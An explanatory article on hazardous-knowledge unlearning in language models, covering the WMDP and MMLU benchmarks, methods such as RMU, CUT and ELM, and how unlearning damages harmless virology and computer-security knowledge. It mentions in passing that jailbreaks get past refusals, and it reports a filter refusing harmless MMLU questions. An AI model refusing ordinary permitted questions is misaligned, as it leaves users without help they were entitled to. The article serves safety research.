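# Collateral damage of hazardous-knowledge unlearning: what models lose in biology, medicine, chemistry and computing

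## What is hazardous-knowledge unlearning, and what counts as collateral damage?

Hazardous-knowledge unlearning changes a trained language model so that it loses knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, without retraining it from scratch. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text, and it stores what it learned from its training texts in billions of numbers called weights. Unlearning adjusts these weights, and the change seldom affects only the intended subject. A model that has lost knowledge of dangerous virus research may also do worse on the virology that medical students learn, and one that has lost attack techniques may do worse on computer security in general. Researchers call such unintended losses collateral damage.

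Machine unlearning began as a privacy technique. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their data, and computer scientists looked for ways to remove it from models as well as databases. Unlearning was later applied to weapons knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this use by introducing both a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it, and much of the later work on collateral damage uses one or the other. Most of the measurements come from openly available models with 7 to 34 billion weights, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

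### Why remove knowledge instead of training the model to refuse?

Most developers guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the model's weights, and users keep finding prompts (jailbreaks) that get past the refusal. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that a successful jailbreak can't retrieve it. The Center for AI Safety makes this case for unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a web page for general readers that has the same title as the paper.

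Developers could also filter dangerous texts out of the training data beforehand, but only if they control the original training. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) argues that repeating a training run on filtered data costs too much for large models. Unlearning is cheaper than retraining when the model already exists.

Researchers dispute how much unlearning actually removes. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that methods which rely on fine-tuning (a short round of further training) typically mask a capability and leave most of the mechanism that produces it unchanged. If so, users lose harmless knowledge in exchange for less protection than the test scores suggest.

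Li and colleagues expected unlearning to make a model somewhat less useful to legitimate users. They proposed giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. This helps people who can obtain approval, but a student, or a hospital doctor with a passing question about a virus, would still be using the unlearned model.

### Forget sets and retain sets

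Every unlearning method needs examples of what to remove, the forget set, and nearly all also use examples of what to keep, the retain set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives exact definitions that come from privacy work. The forget set is part of the dataset *D* on which a developer trained the model, and the retain set is the rest of *D*. The ideal result is the model the developer would have got by training on the retain set alone. In that setting, collateral damage is whatever that ideal model can do and the unlearned model can't.

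No such standard exists for hazardous knowledge, because nobody has a list of every document from which a model learned something useful to an attacker. *ICCU* (2026), a recent paper on a different removal technique, notes that the hazardous material overlaps substantially with the ordinary text that models learn from. The forget set is therefore a sample meant to represent a whole domain. For biology, Li and colleagues collected the research papers that their question writers had drawn on. For computing, they gathered passages from the code-sharing site GitHub and had another language model pick out the ones about offensive techniques. They kept the test questions out of the process because they wanted methods that generalise from a limited sample to everything dangerous in the domain. This generalisation also creates the risk of collateral damage.

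The retain set is also only a sample. Li and colleagues built one retain set from general biology papers, leaving out anything that matched the topics of their questions, and another from text on ordinary programming subjects. They used neither, because their method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. Instead they used Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles.

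(The term has a second use that can confuse. Some papers call a *test* of general knowledge the retain set, although nobody trains on it during unlearning. The texts that hold knowledge in place and the questions that check whether it stayed there are different things.)

### The two standard tests

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every one. (The Center for AI Safety's page gives 4,157 questions, the size of the first release.)

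| Part | Questions | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Bioweapons and bioterrorism, with reverse genetics (449 together); enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (233); dual-use virology (228); viral vector research (228); expanding access (135) |
| Cyber | 1,987 | Vulnerability discovery and weaponization (1,242); exploitation (272); background knowledge (271); post-exploitation (182); reconnaissance (20) |
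| Chemistry | 408 | General knowledge (127); synthesis (78); deployment (65); miscellaneous (42); sourcing (41); analysis (21); purification (19); bypassing detection (15) |

"Dual-use" knowledge has both good and harmful uses. Reverse genetics means reconstructing viruses from their genetic material. Viral vectors are viruses that scientists use to carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy.

The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues instead asked about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous kind, and withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the background an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't prove the model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows.

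To check what a model still knows after unlearning, most researchers use MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. They designed it to measure how much language models know in general, not to detect damage from unlearning. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to law and professional medicine. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. The test set contains 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 for each subject. Virology, college biology, college computer science and computer security are separate subjects, so a reader who has the subject scores can check the fields closest to the removed material.

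Papers more often give a single retention score, usually accuracy on all of MMLU, which is meant to show that the model kept its other abilities. *ICCU*, for example, checks for collateral damage using accuracy pooled across all 57 subjects.

Both tests have four options per question, so blind guessing scores about 25%. A model that falls from 50% to 25% on a subject is therefore doing no better than guessing. Its above-chance accuracy, which is accuracy minus the 25 points expected from guessing, has fallen from 25 points to zero. On a subject with 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a small change may be noise.

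### How the main methods work

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this process to make the text in the forget set less probable. It has no natural stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues found that, when used alone, it soon ruins the whole model, which then produces gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

Gradient difference raises the model's prediction error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, as described in *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which models must forget invented authors. If *L* is the average error on a set of texts, *F* the forget set and *R* the retain set, the method adjusts the model's weights to minimize *L*(*R*) − *L*(*F*).

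Zhang and colleagues developed Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) to slow the model collapse that gradient ascent causes. NPO treats each forget-set text as an example of a bad answer and compares its probability under the current model with its probability under the original one. As the text becomes less probable, the training updates that lower its probability get smaller. They show mathematically that this makes the model approach collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent. In practice, they also add a retain-set term.

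Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), developed by Li and colleagues, changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. It pushes one layer's activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random direction, strongly enough that later layers can make little use of them. It keeps that layer's activations for retain-set text close to their original values.

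Gandikota and colleagues developed Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which runs the forget-set texts through the original model twice, once with an introduction presenting the writer as an expert in the dangerous subject and once with an introduction presenting the writer as a novice. ELM then trains the model to assign higher probability to words that the novice introduction makes more likely than the expert one does. A retain-set loss term keeps the model's behaviour on other text close to the original, and smaller models get a further term to keep their sentences fluent.

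These methods all depend heavily on the retain set to protect harmless knowledge. If the retain set contains little virology, the training does little to preserve the model's knowledge of virology.

### When does a loss count as damage?

The usual statements of the goal of unlearning leave out harmless questions related to the erased material. Barez and colleagues write that performance must stay the same on tasks "unrelated to the forget corpus". Gandikota and colleagues have a matching criterion, specificity, and check it on benchmarks unrelated to the erased material.

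Li and colleagues sort knowledge by topic into three levels of hazard. The lowest is basic knowledge to preserve, such as the fact that mitochondria power the cell or that ransomware is a kind of malware. The highest is working instructions for weapons. WMDP tests the middle level, which includes expert virology and reverse genetics, and unlearning is meant to remove this level in order to block the highest. A successful method will therefore remove knowledge that is not itself a weapon. Dual-use virology and viral vectors alone account for 456 of the 1,273 biology questions, more than a third. Li and colleagues grant that viral vector research has significant medical benefits, but they believe that wide public access to information about it adds little and could do harm. Weakness on viral vectors is therefore an intended effect of unlearning.

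So some loss in virology is deliberate, but not all of it. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "unlearns too much", because it also removed introductory virology and computer security. They wrote mainly about offensive knowledge, since removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols would hurt legitimate users. They also did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

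Separating topics still leaves many cases undecided, such as where "expert-level" material begins in a university virology course. To count losses, researchers need a rule they can apply to individual questions, and they have come up with several.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well, that the unlearned model answers badly, and that can't be answered from the information in the forget set. The last condition separates intended from unintended loss. If the forget set explains what COVID-19 is, a harmless question asking what COVID-19 is doesn't count as a hole, even if the model now answers it badly. Ko and colleagues use a language model to apply this filter. They look for holes close to the removed material, using its keywords, and also in subjects with no visible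 connection to it.

This rule is strict and fairly easy to check, but it depends on what the forget set contains rather than on what is dangerous. Research papers are full of harmless background, and if a paper is in the forget set, losing that background doesn't count as a hole. The rule also fits poorly with the aim of generalising. If the model lost a dangerous fact that the forget set didn't mention, the rule would count that as a hole, even though Li and colleagues hoped for that kind of loss. In practice, Ko and colleagues avoid this problem by generating harmless questions.

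In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) define collateral damage by whether each question is safe. They had a language model sort the hazardous WMDP questions into 25 categories and write boundary questions for each, which were meant to be expert-level, close in subject and safe to publish. They count any significant drop on these questions as damage. This is probably what a working scientist would mean by the word, but it depends heavily on judging correctly which questions are safe. A human expert reviewed the cybersecurity questions, but only a language model approved the biology questions, because a proper review would have taken too much of highly specialised people's time. Since the categories come from WMDP, some boundary questions may also concern topics that Li and colleagues wanted removed.

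Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, do without a dividing line. They measure how far accuracy falls on each topic and plot the fall against the topic's distance in meaning from the removed one. In symbols, if *U*(θ, *c′*) is the original model's accuracy on topic *c′* and *U*(θ′, *c′*) the unlearned model's, the ripple effect at distance *x* from the target *c* is

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\,c' :\, d(c,c') = x}\big[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,\big],$$

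the average loss over all topics at that distance. The result is a ripple curve instead of a verdict. Rinberg and colleagues say only that the loss should be large near the target and small far away, and they leave the shape in between to whoever uses the model. Distance in meaning isn't danger, of course. It isn't always meaning either: among the nearest Wikipedia neighbours of Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, their system returned a music album and the blood orange.

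The rules can classify the same loss differently. Suppose an unlearned model can no longer explain how gene therapy uses a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Li and colleagues' categories put this under viral vectors, so the loss looks intended. For Ko and colleagues, it depends on whether a paper in the forget set contains the explanation. Diamant and colleagues would count it as damage if the question was hard enough for their set. On a ripple curve, it would be a loss near the target. Damage figures from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

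### Is spillover unavoidable, or an accident of method?

Barez and colleagues give a reason to expect some collateral damage from any unlearning method. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capability, which arises when many pieces of knowledge work together. A dangerous capability can arise from pieces that are harmless one by one, so a model that has lost a specific chemical synthesis might rebuild the ability from the general chemistry it kept. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that fully removing the capability would mean removing the harmless pieces too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a policy-focused paper, makes much the same point about dangerous information that is latent in harmless training data, but adds that removing all knowledge of high school chemistry would probably be too broad.

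The argument is conceptual and conditional, and its examples are mostly about what models might do. If a developer insists that the model must be unable to reconstruct a capability, then harmless knowledge has to be removed. It doesn't follow that any particular loss served that purpose. A model that fails introductory virology may or may not be less able to help an attacker, and that would have to be measured separately. Starting from the same premise, a developer could instead leave the harmless knowledge in place and accept that unlearning can't give full protection. This is closer to the position of Barez and colleagues, who recommend unlearning as only one part of a wider set of safeguards.

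Other losses seem accidental. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a gradient-based method may suppress two concepts because they often appear together in the training text, even when neither helps anyone understand the other. Li and colleagues attribute RMU's imprecision to their use of Wikitext as the retain set, which did not identify exactly which knowledge to keep, and they urged others to try the specialised biology and computing sets. Gandikota and colleagues accept that knowledge in language models is often entangled, but they treat this as an engineering problem and add a retain-set term to address it. If they are right, better methods should recover much of what current ones lose.

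Collateral damage can come both from the removal itself and from the method used, and Rinberg and colleagues accept both explanations. Comparing methods helps show how much each contributes. Loss caused by the removal itself should appear whichever method is used. If two methods remove the same amount of hazardous knowledge but one does more harm to nearby knowledge, the extra harm comes from the method. Rinberg and colleagues tried eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and each produced a distinct curve, so the method very likely causes some of the damage. How much is harder to measure, because methods rarely remove the same amount. When Gandikota and colleagues ran two of the methods on that model, RMU left accuracy on the biology part of WMDP at 46%, while ELM lowered it to 32%.

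## How much virology and computer security did the first measurements show being lost?

Li and colleagues published the first figures along with WMDP itself. They removed hazardous biology and cyber knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and then looked at the four MMLU subjects closest to what they had removed. These are its scores before and after RMU, in percent:

| Test | Questions | Original Zephyr-7B | After RMU |
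|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| Computer security | 100 | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| College biology | 144 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| College computer science | 100 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

In virology, the model's correct answers fell from 87 to 43 out of 166, and guessing would get about 41 or 42. In computer security, it answered 20 fewer of the 100 questions correctly. Scores in the broader subjects hardly changed. The overall score hardly changed either, because virology accounts for only 166 of the 14,042 questions.

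Because of this pattern, the paper concludes that its method "unlearns too much", which fits the table's results for the two subjects nearest to the removed material. The abstract is more positive. It describes the model as keeping its general abilities in areas such as biology and computer science, and the results for the two college subjects support that description.

### Correcting for guesswork

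A fall from 52.4% to 25.9% looks like the loss of half the model's virology, but its above-chance accuracy almost disappeared. The share of above-chance accuracy that a model loses is

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{before} - \text{after}}{\text{before} - 25}.$$

Virology accuracy fell by 26.5 of the 27.4 percentage points it had been above chance, a loss of about 97%. By the same measure, computer security lost 50%, college biology 11%, college computer science 4% and MMLU as a whole 3%.

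(Above-chance accuracy isn't quite the share of questions to which the model knows the answer. If it either knows an answer or guesses among the four options, it knows the above-chance score divided by 75, so Zephyr went from knowing about 37% of the virology answers to about 1%. The share lost comes out the same.)

With the same correction applied to the hazardous questions, Zephyr lost about 84% of its above-chance accuracy on the biology part of WMDP. On these figures, accuracy fell further on the harmless subject than on the target.

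The virology test had only 166 questions, so a score of 25.9% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 19% to 33%. At the top of that range, the model would have lost only about 72% of its above-chance accuracy in virology. The data therefore don't establish that virology suffered more than the hazardous material, but they do show a loss of roughly the same size in a subject that the unlearning was supposed to leave alone.

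### The first release of the method shows the same pattern

Before RMU, Li and colleagues released another method with WMDP, called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). Both methods push the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original values, but RMU uses a random direction, while CUT used one meant to make the model process the text as a novice would. CUT found this direction by running the original model on two short prompts, one describing a novice in a topic such as bioterrorism and the other an expert, and taking the difference between the resulting activations.

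The scores also cover a second model, Yi-34B, which has 34 billion weights, and three older unlearning methods for comparison with CUT. GPT-4, without any unlearning, shows roughly what a strong model of the time could score.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
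| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 50.0 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 57.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 40.3 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.4 | 37.3 | 41.0 | 62.0 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 51.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 40.4 | 55.0 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 41.5 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 56.6 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 67.0 | 72.9 |
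| Yi-34B, CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 27.7 | 46.0 | 81.9 | 52.0 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4, original | 81.6 | 51.8 | 58.2 | 84.5 | 93.9 | 69.0 | 83.4 |

On Zephyr, CUT reduced virology accuracy to 22.9%, slightly below chance, and RMU reduced it to 25.9%, a difference of five questions. Li and colleagues had argued that a direction built from novice and expert prompts would be more precise than a generic one, but virology fell to about chance with either. The choice of direction therefore probably did not cause the loss. The two methods also share other features, including Wikitext as the retain set, and this comparison can't rule those out as causes.

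Yi-34B started with more knowledge and lost more of it in most of these subjects. Its computer security score fell by 38 points, which is 64% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 34% for Zephyr under CUT. It also lost 15 points in college computer science, where Zephyr lost little. Its overall MMLU score fell by 3.9 points. Its larger size evidently did not protect it, but two models are too few to show how size affects these losses in general.

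Yi lost almost equal shares of its above-chance scores on harmless virology (91%) and on the hazardous WMDP biology questions (88%). The gap was wider for Zephyr under CUT, which lost all of its above-chance virology score and 89% of its above-chance WMDP biology score.

In every RMU and CUT result above, virology lost a larger share of its above-chance accuracy than computer security, although Li and colleagues had thought biology the better candidate for unlearning. They reasoned that some dangerous biological knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, is of little use for defence, whereas most knowledge of computer security is useful to both attackers and defenders. The results don't refute this, since knowing introductory virology isn't the same as being able to develop countermeasures. But they suggest that a method can fail to separate two kinds of knowledge even when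 people can easily tell them apart.

#### The weaker methods

The three older methods left Zephyr scoring about 40% in virology, well above CUT, largely because they removed less of all the knowledge they targeted. They also damaged subjects unrelated to weapons.

LLMU, an earlier method for language models, is the clearest failure. It removed 15% of Zephyr's above-chance accuracy on hazardous biology and 40% of that on MMLU as a whole. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which weakens the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, removed 25% and 51%, respectively. Li and colleagues adapted SSD from image classifiers to text.

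SCRUB did better. It uses the original model as a teacher, alternately pushing the new model's predictions away from the teacher's on the forget set and pulling them back on the retain set. It removed 55% of the above-chance score on hazardous biology, 42% in virology and 20% on all of MMLU. The model answered only one fewer computer security question correctly, but its hazardous cyber score also stayed fairly high. Li and colleagues suggest that SCRUB may have been held back by having only a sample of the relevant texts, a condition under which earlier work had found it weak.

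None of the three fairly tests whether virology knowledge could have survived a thorough removal. To show that it could, a method would have to preserve that knowledge while lowering the hazardous score as far as CUT did.

#### The same test with harmless targets

As well as weapons knowledge, Li and colleagues tried to remove three ordinary areas of MMLU (physics, law and economics) from Zephyr using CUT, and checked a closely related subject that was supposed to survive. They chose these areas because they seemed fairly separate from the rest of the test.

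| Area removed | Score on that area | Related subject to be kept | Score on related subject | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | College and high school mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |

Jurisprudence lost 84% of its above-chance accuracy. Mathematics held up, but Zephyr had started less than 10 points above chance, so it had little to lose. The law result helps in interpreting the virology one because it shows that spillover is not peculiar to biology texts. The choice of neighbouring subject also makes a large difference, since it is much easier to imagine knowing mathematics without physics than law without jurisprudence.

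### Which of these drops are larger than the noise?

Li and colleagues give no margins of error for the subject scores, and some MMLU subjects have few questions. Virology has 166, and the same model would have scored a little differently on another 166. To judge a drop, one needs to know how much the choice of questions can change the score.

The standard formulas are in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to applying ordinary statistics to tests of language models. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

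$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squares. A difference of more than 1.96 times that figure would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if nothing had really changed.

Zephyr's virology score has a standard error of 3.9 points before RMU and 3.4 points after it. The standard error of the difference is 5.2 points, so a drop has to exceed about 10.1 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The actual drop was 26.5 points. The next table has the same comparison for the other subjects. Each cell gives the drop in points, with the significance threshold in brackets.

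| Subject | Zephyr-7B, RMU | Zephyr-7B, CUT | Yi-34B, CUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 26.5 (10.1) | 29.5 (9.9) | 28.9 (10.2) |
| Computer security | 20.0 (13.5) | 13.0 (13.6) | 38.0 (12.1) |
| College biology | 4.9 (11.0) | 0.7 (11.0) | 6.3 (8.2) |
| College computer science | 1.0 (13.9) | 3.0 (13.8) | 15.0 (13.4) |

The virology losses are far too large to be due to chance, as are the computer security losses for Zephyr under RMU and for Yi. Zephyr's 13-point computer security loss under CUT falls just short of statistical significance. Yi's loss in college computer science is barely significant, and one marginal result among twelve comparisons is weak evidence. None of the college biology losses is significant.

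Zephyr's 4.9-point fall in college biology under RMU is within the noise, but that doesn't mean the model kept its knowledge of the subject. With 144 questions, the result is compatible with no loss at all and also with a loss of nearly 16 points. It is plausible that RMU preserves general biology, but this subject alone can't establish it.

Comparing the model's answers question by question, before and after unlearning, gives a sharper test. Both scores come from the same questions, so the effect of chance in which questions were chosen partly cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) works through an example with a programming test of 164 questions, almost exactly the size of MMLU's virology section. For two models scoring about 50%, the difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the scores are compared separately, but only about 8 if the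 answers are paired.

A paired test needs the result on every question, which subject totals don't supply. In college biology, for example, Zephyr had a net loss of seven questions. If seven answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the loss would be statistically significant in a paired test. If 22 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the net loss would still be seven but could easily be due to chance.

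The gain from pairing may also be smaller in virology than Wang's example suggests. Pairing helps when two models tend to get the same questions right. A model reduced to guessing is right only by chance, so its results correlate little with the original model's. The cautious thresholds in the table are therefore probably about right for the subjects where accuracy collapsed.

These formulas leave out two other sources of error, the testing set-up and the unlearning run itself. The original Zephyr-7B, with no unlearning, scored 65.3% in college biology in the first release and 68.1% in the later one, and its computer security score rose from 63% to 65%. A change in the test software or the prompt may be responsible, and differences of two or three points between the releases are too small to interpret. RMU also picks its direction at random, so a second run could damage the neighbouring subjects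 slightly more or less, and a single score per subject doesn't show that variation.

### Faulty questions in the virology test

The introductory virology questions are also a problem. GPT-4 scored only 58.2% on them, within two points of the much smaller Yi-34B, but it scored 93.9% in college biology and 81.6% on the expert questions about hazardous biology. GPT-4 is unlikely to know advanced virology better than the basics.

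Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found the likely reason. They had experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, looking up the original source where they could find one. Virology was by far the worst subject. Of its 100 questions, 57 were faulty: 33 had the wrong answer marked as correct, 14 were unclear, 4 had no correct option, 4 had more than one and 2 had garbled options. Many of the wrong answer keys belonged to fairly simple questions, which suggests that something went wrong when the compilers copied them from the source, mostly a virology textbook. (The count of 57 is itself approximate. Agreement among the checkers was good in virology but well short of what they reached in chemistry or logic.)

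Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models on MMLU virology. All ten scored between 55% and 60% on the full subject, and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. GPT-4, for example, rose from 60% to 86%. So in practice, a good model of that time could get at most about 60% on the full subject.

These faults change how to read the losses from unlearning, because they narrow the gap in score between a model that knows the subject and one that guesses. A wrong answer key lowers the score of the model that knows the subject, but the one that guesses still scores 25%, since it picks the marked option a quarter of the time whether or not that option is correct. On a question with a wrong key, forgetting even raises the expected score, because a model that knows the right answer gets no credit, while one that has forgotten it and guesses gets credit one time in four.

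If GPT-4 could only guess at virology questions, its score would fall by 35 points on the full subject, from 60% to 25%, but by 61 points on the sound questions. The standard test would therefore show little more than half of the loss.

Zephyr's true loss was probably larger than 26.5 points for the same reason. GPT-4's two scores imply that it got about 40% of the faulty questions "right". If the original Zephyr did about as well on them, it must have scored around 69% on the sound ones to reach 52.4% overall. A fall from there to guessing would be about 44 points. This rough estimate may well be off, since a weaker model might not handle muddled questions as GPT-4 does, but 26.5 points is fairly clearly too low.

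Faulty questions have less effect on the above-chance percentage. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, they shrink its above-chance score by about the same factor before and after unlearning, so the share lost barely changes. But they make that share less certain, because only about 70 of the 166 questions behind the 97% are sound if the sample is typical.

Gema and colleagues found only 3 faulty questions among the 100 in computer security, all with wrong answer keys, and GPT-4 scored 84.5% on the subject. College computer science also had 3 faulty questions, and college biology had 2. So few faulty questions can't explain why Zephyr lost 20 points in computer security under RMU, or why Yi lost 38 under CUT.

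## Why can the overall score hold steady while a neighbouring subject collapses?

After RMU, Zephyr-7B correctly answered 44 fewer virology questions and 20 fewer computer security questions. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so losing those 64 correct answers lowered the overall score by less than half a percentage point. Someone who read only the overall score would miss a loss that anyone asking Zephyr about viruses would notice at once.

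### The arithmetic of averaging

When a test pools all its questions, each subject counts in proportion to its length. If subject *s* has *n<sub>s</sub>* of the *N* questions and the model scores *a<sub>s</sub>* on it, the overall score *A* and its change after unlearning are

$$A = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,a_s, \qquad \Delta A = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,\Delta a_s .$$

The fraction *n<sub>s</sub>*/*N* is the subject's weight. Virology has 166 questions and a weight of 1.2%, and computer security has 100 and a weight of 0.7%. Both have fewer questions than the average MMLU subject, which has about 246.

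The alternative is to average the 57 subject scores, which gives every subject a weight of 1/57, or 1.8%. This makes the losses slightly more visible:

| Change in Zephyr-7B | Correct answers lost | Fall in pooled score (points) | Fall in average of subject scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, as measured after RMU | 44 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Computer security, as measured after RMU | 20 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
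| Both, as measured | 64 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Both, if the model could only guess | about 86 | 0.61 | 1.18 |

The last row is the worst case for Zephyr, and it lowers the pooled score by 0.6 points. A stronger model could lose more, but even one with perfect scores in both subjects would lose only 1.4 points overall if its accuracy in them fell to chance.

Zephyr's overall score fell by one point, or about 140 questions. The four subjects closest to the removed material (virology, computer security, college biology and college computer science) account for 72 of these, although they make up less than 4% of the test. The other 53 subjects together lost about 70 questions.

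The overall score doesn't show which subjects got worse. Zephyr's overall score would also have fallen by about one point if the model had been reduced to guessing in virology, computer security and college biology and had lost nothing elsewhere, or if it had become very slightly worse at everything.

Changes this small are also hard to distinguish from noise. With 14,042 questions and a score near 58%, the standard error is about 0.4 points. If the two models' scores are treated as independent, they have to differ by about 1.2 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Completely losing virology and computer security would lower the overall score by only half that much. Comparing the models' answers question by question would lower the threshold, but someone would still have to sort the results by subject to find where the losses were.

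### What four recent papers report

Li and colleagues published scores for those four subjects when they introduced WMDP, so the problem was visible from the start. Four later papers, published between October 2025 and May 2026, all tried to remove WMDP knowledge and all used MMLU to check what was left:

- Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, extended gradient ascent so that it also suppresses the answers the model would otherwise be most likely to give. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who made WMDP.)
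- Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, had a small language model invent and refine the formulas used for unlearning.
- Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested how existing methods hold up over the course of a conversation.
- *ICCU*, by the same two researchers, puts a filter in front of the model and leaves its weights alone.

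| Paper | Models | What protects other knowledge | Retention score for WMDP | Close subject reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | A retain-set term in the training | Overall MMLU | None |
| Batorski and Swoboda | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | A retain-set term in the training | Overall MMLU | None |
| Pan and Wang | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr-7B | Wikidata as retain set for some versions of gradient ascent and NPO | Overall MMLU | None |
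| *ICCU* | Qwen3-14B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Unchanged weights | Overall MMLU accuracy, and the share of MMLU questions refused | None |

These four papers show that recent work can still present an unlearning method for hazardous knowledge without reporting any score from a neighbouring subject. They are too few to show how common this practice is, and two of them are by the same pair of researchers.

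The omission is clearest in Li, Wang and colleagues. They describe the goal of WMDP as suppressing hazardous capabilities while preserving knowledge in adjacent fields, such as general biology and programming. Their results have one column for retained knowledge, overall MMLU, which they call a "sanity check". It can serve as one, but it doesn't test whether knowledge in those adjacent fields was preserved.

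#### Refusals have the same problem

The same arithmetic applies to the method in *ICCU*, which doesn't change the model's weights. Its filter measures how close a question is in meaning to groups of forget-set questions. If the question is close enough, a language model checks it against written rules describing the forbidden topics, and the system refuses to answer if a rule matches. The system may also refuse harmless questions.

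With Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the filter refused 3.3% of MMLU, which the paper presents as very little. That is about 460 questions, while virology and computer security together have only 266. The filter could have refused every question in both subjects and nearly 200 others.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and only the cyber rules switched on, the filter refused 3.0% of MMLU, or about 420 questions. Only 100 MMLU questions are on computer security, so at least three-quarters of the refusals were in other subjects. Still, the closeness check is designed to pass questions that resemble the forget set, and a pooled refusal rate doesn't show how many of the refused questions were ordinary virology.

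The same applies to any method that leaves the model unchanged on most questions. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) alter a model's activations only when a question resembles the forget set. They tested this mainly on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, where the general score of three Llama models stayed within 0.01 of its original value. They attribute this to the gate, since the original model answers any question that doesn't trigger it. If few questions trigger the gate, a steady average is almost guaranteed, so it is more useful to measure how the model performs on harmless questions that do trigger it.

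### How tuning can trade away a neighbouring subject

Unlearning methods have settings, such as how strongly to push against the forget set and how many training steps to take. Researchers usually try several combinations and keep the best one. If they judge the combinations partly by overall MMLU, this choice will protect the overall score, but it will protect virology only to the extent that virology affects that score.

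Batorski and Swoboda give an unusually explicit example. Their system tests 65 formulas in each search. It starts with ten, keeps the best five and makes five variations of each, then keeps the best three of those and makes ten variations of each. It ranks them by

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Utility} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Forgetting}.$$

For WMDP, the paper lists overall MMLU accuracy as the measure of utility and accuracy on the biology questions as the measure of forgetting. The search therefore seems to have optimised the same MMLU score that the paper reports as its result.

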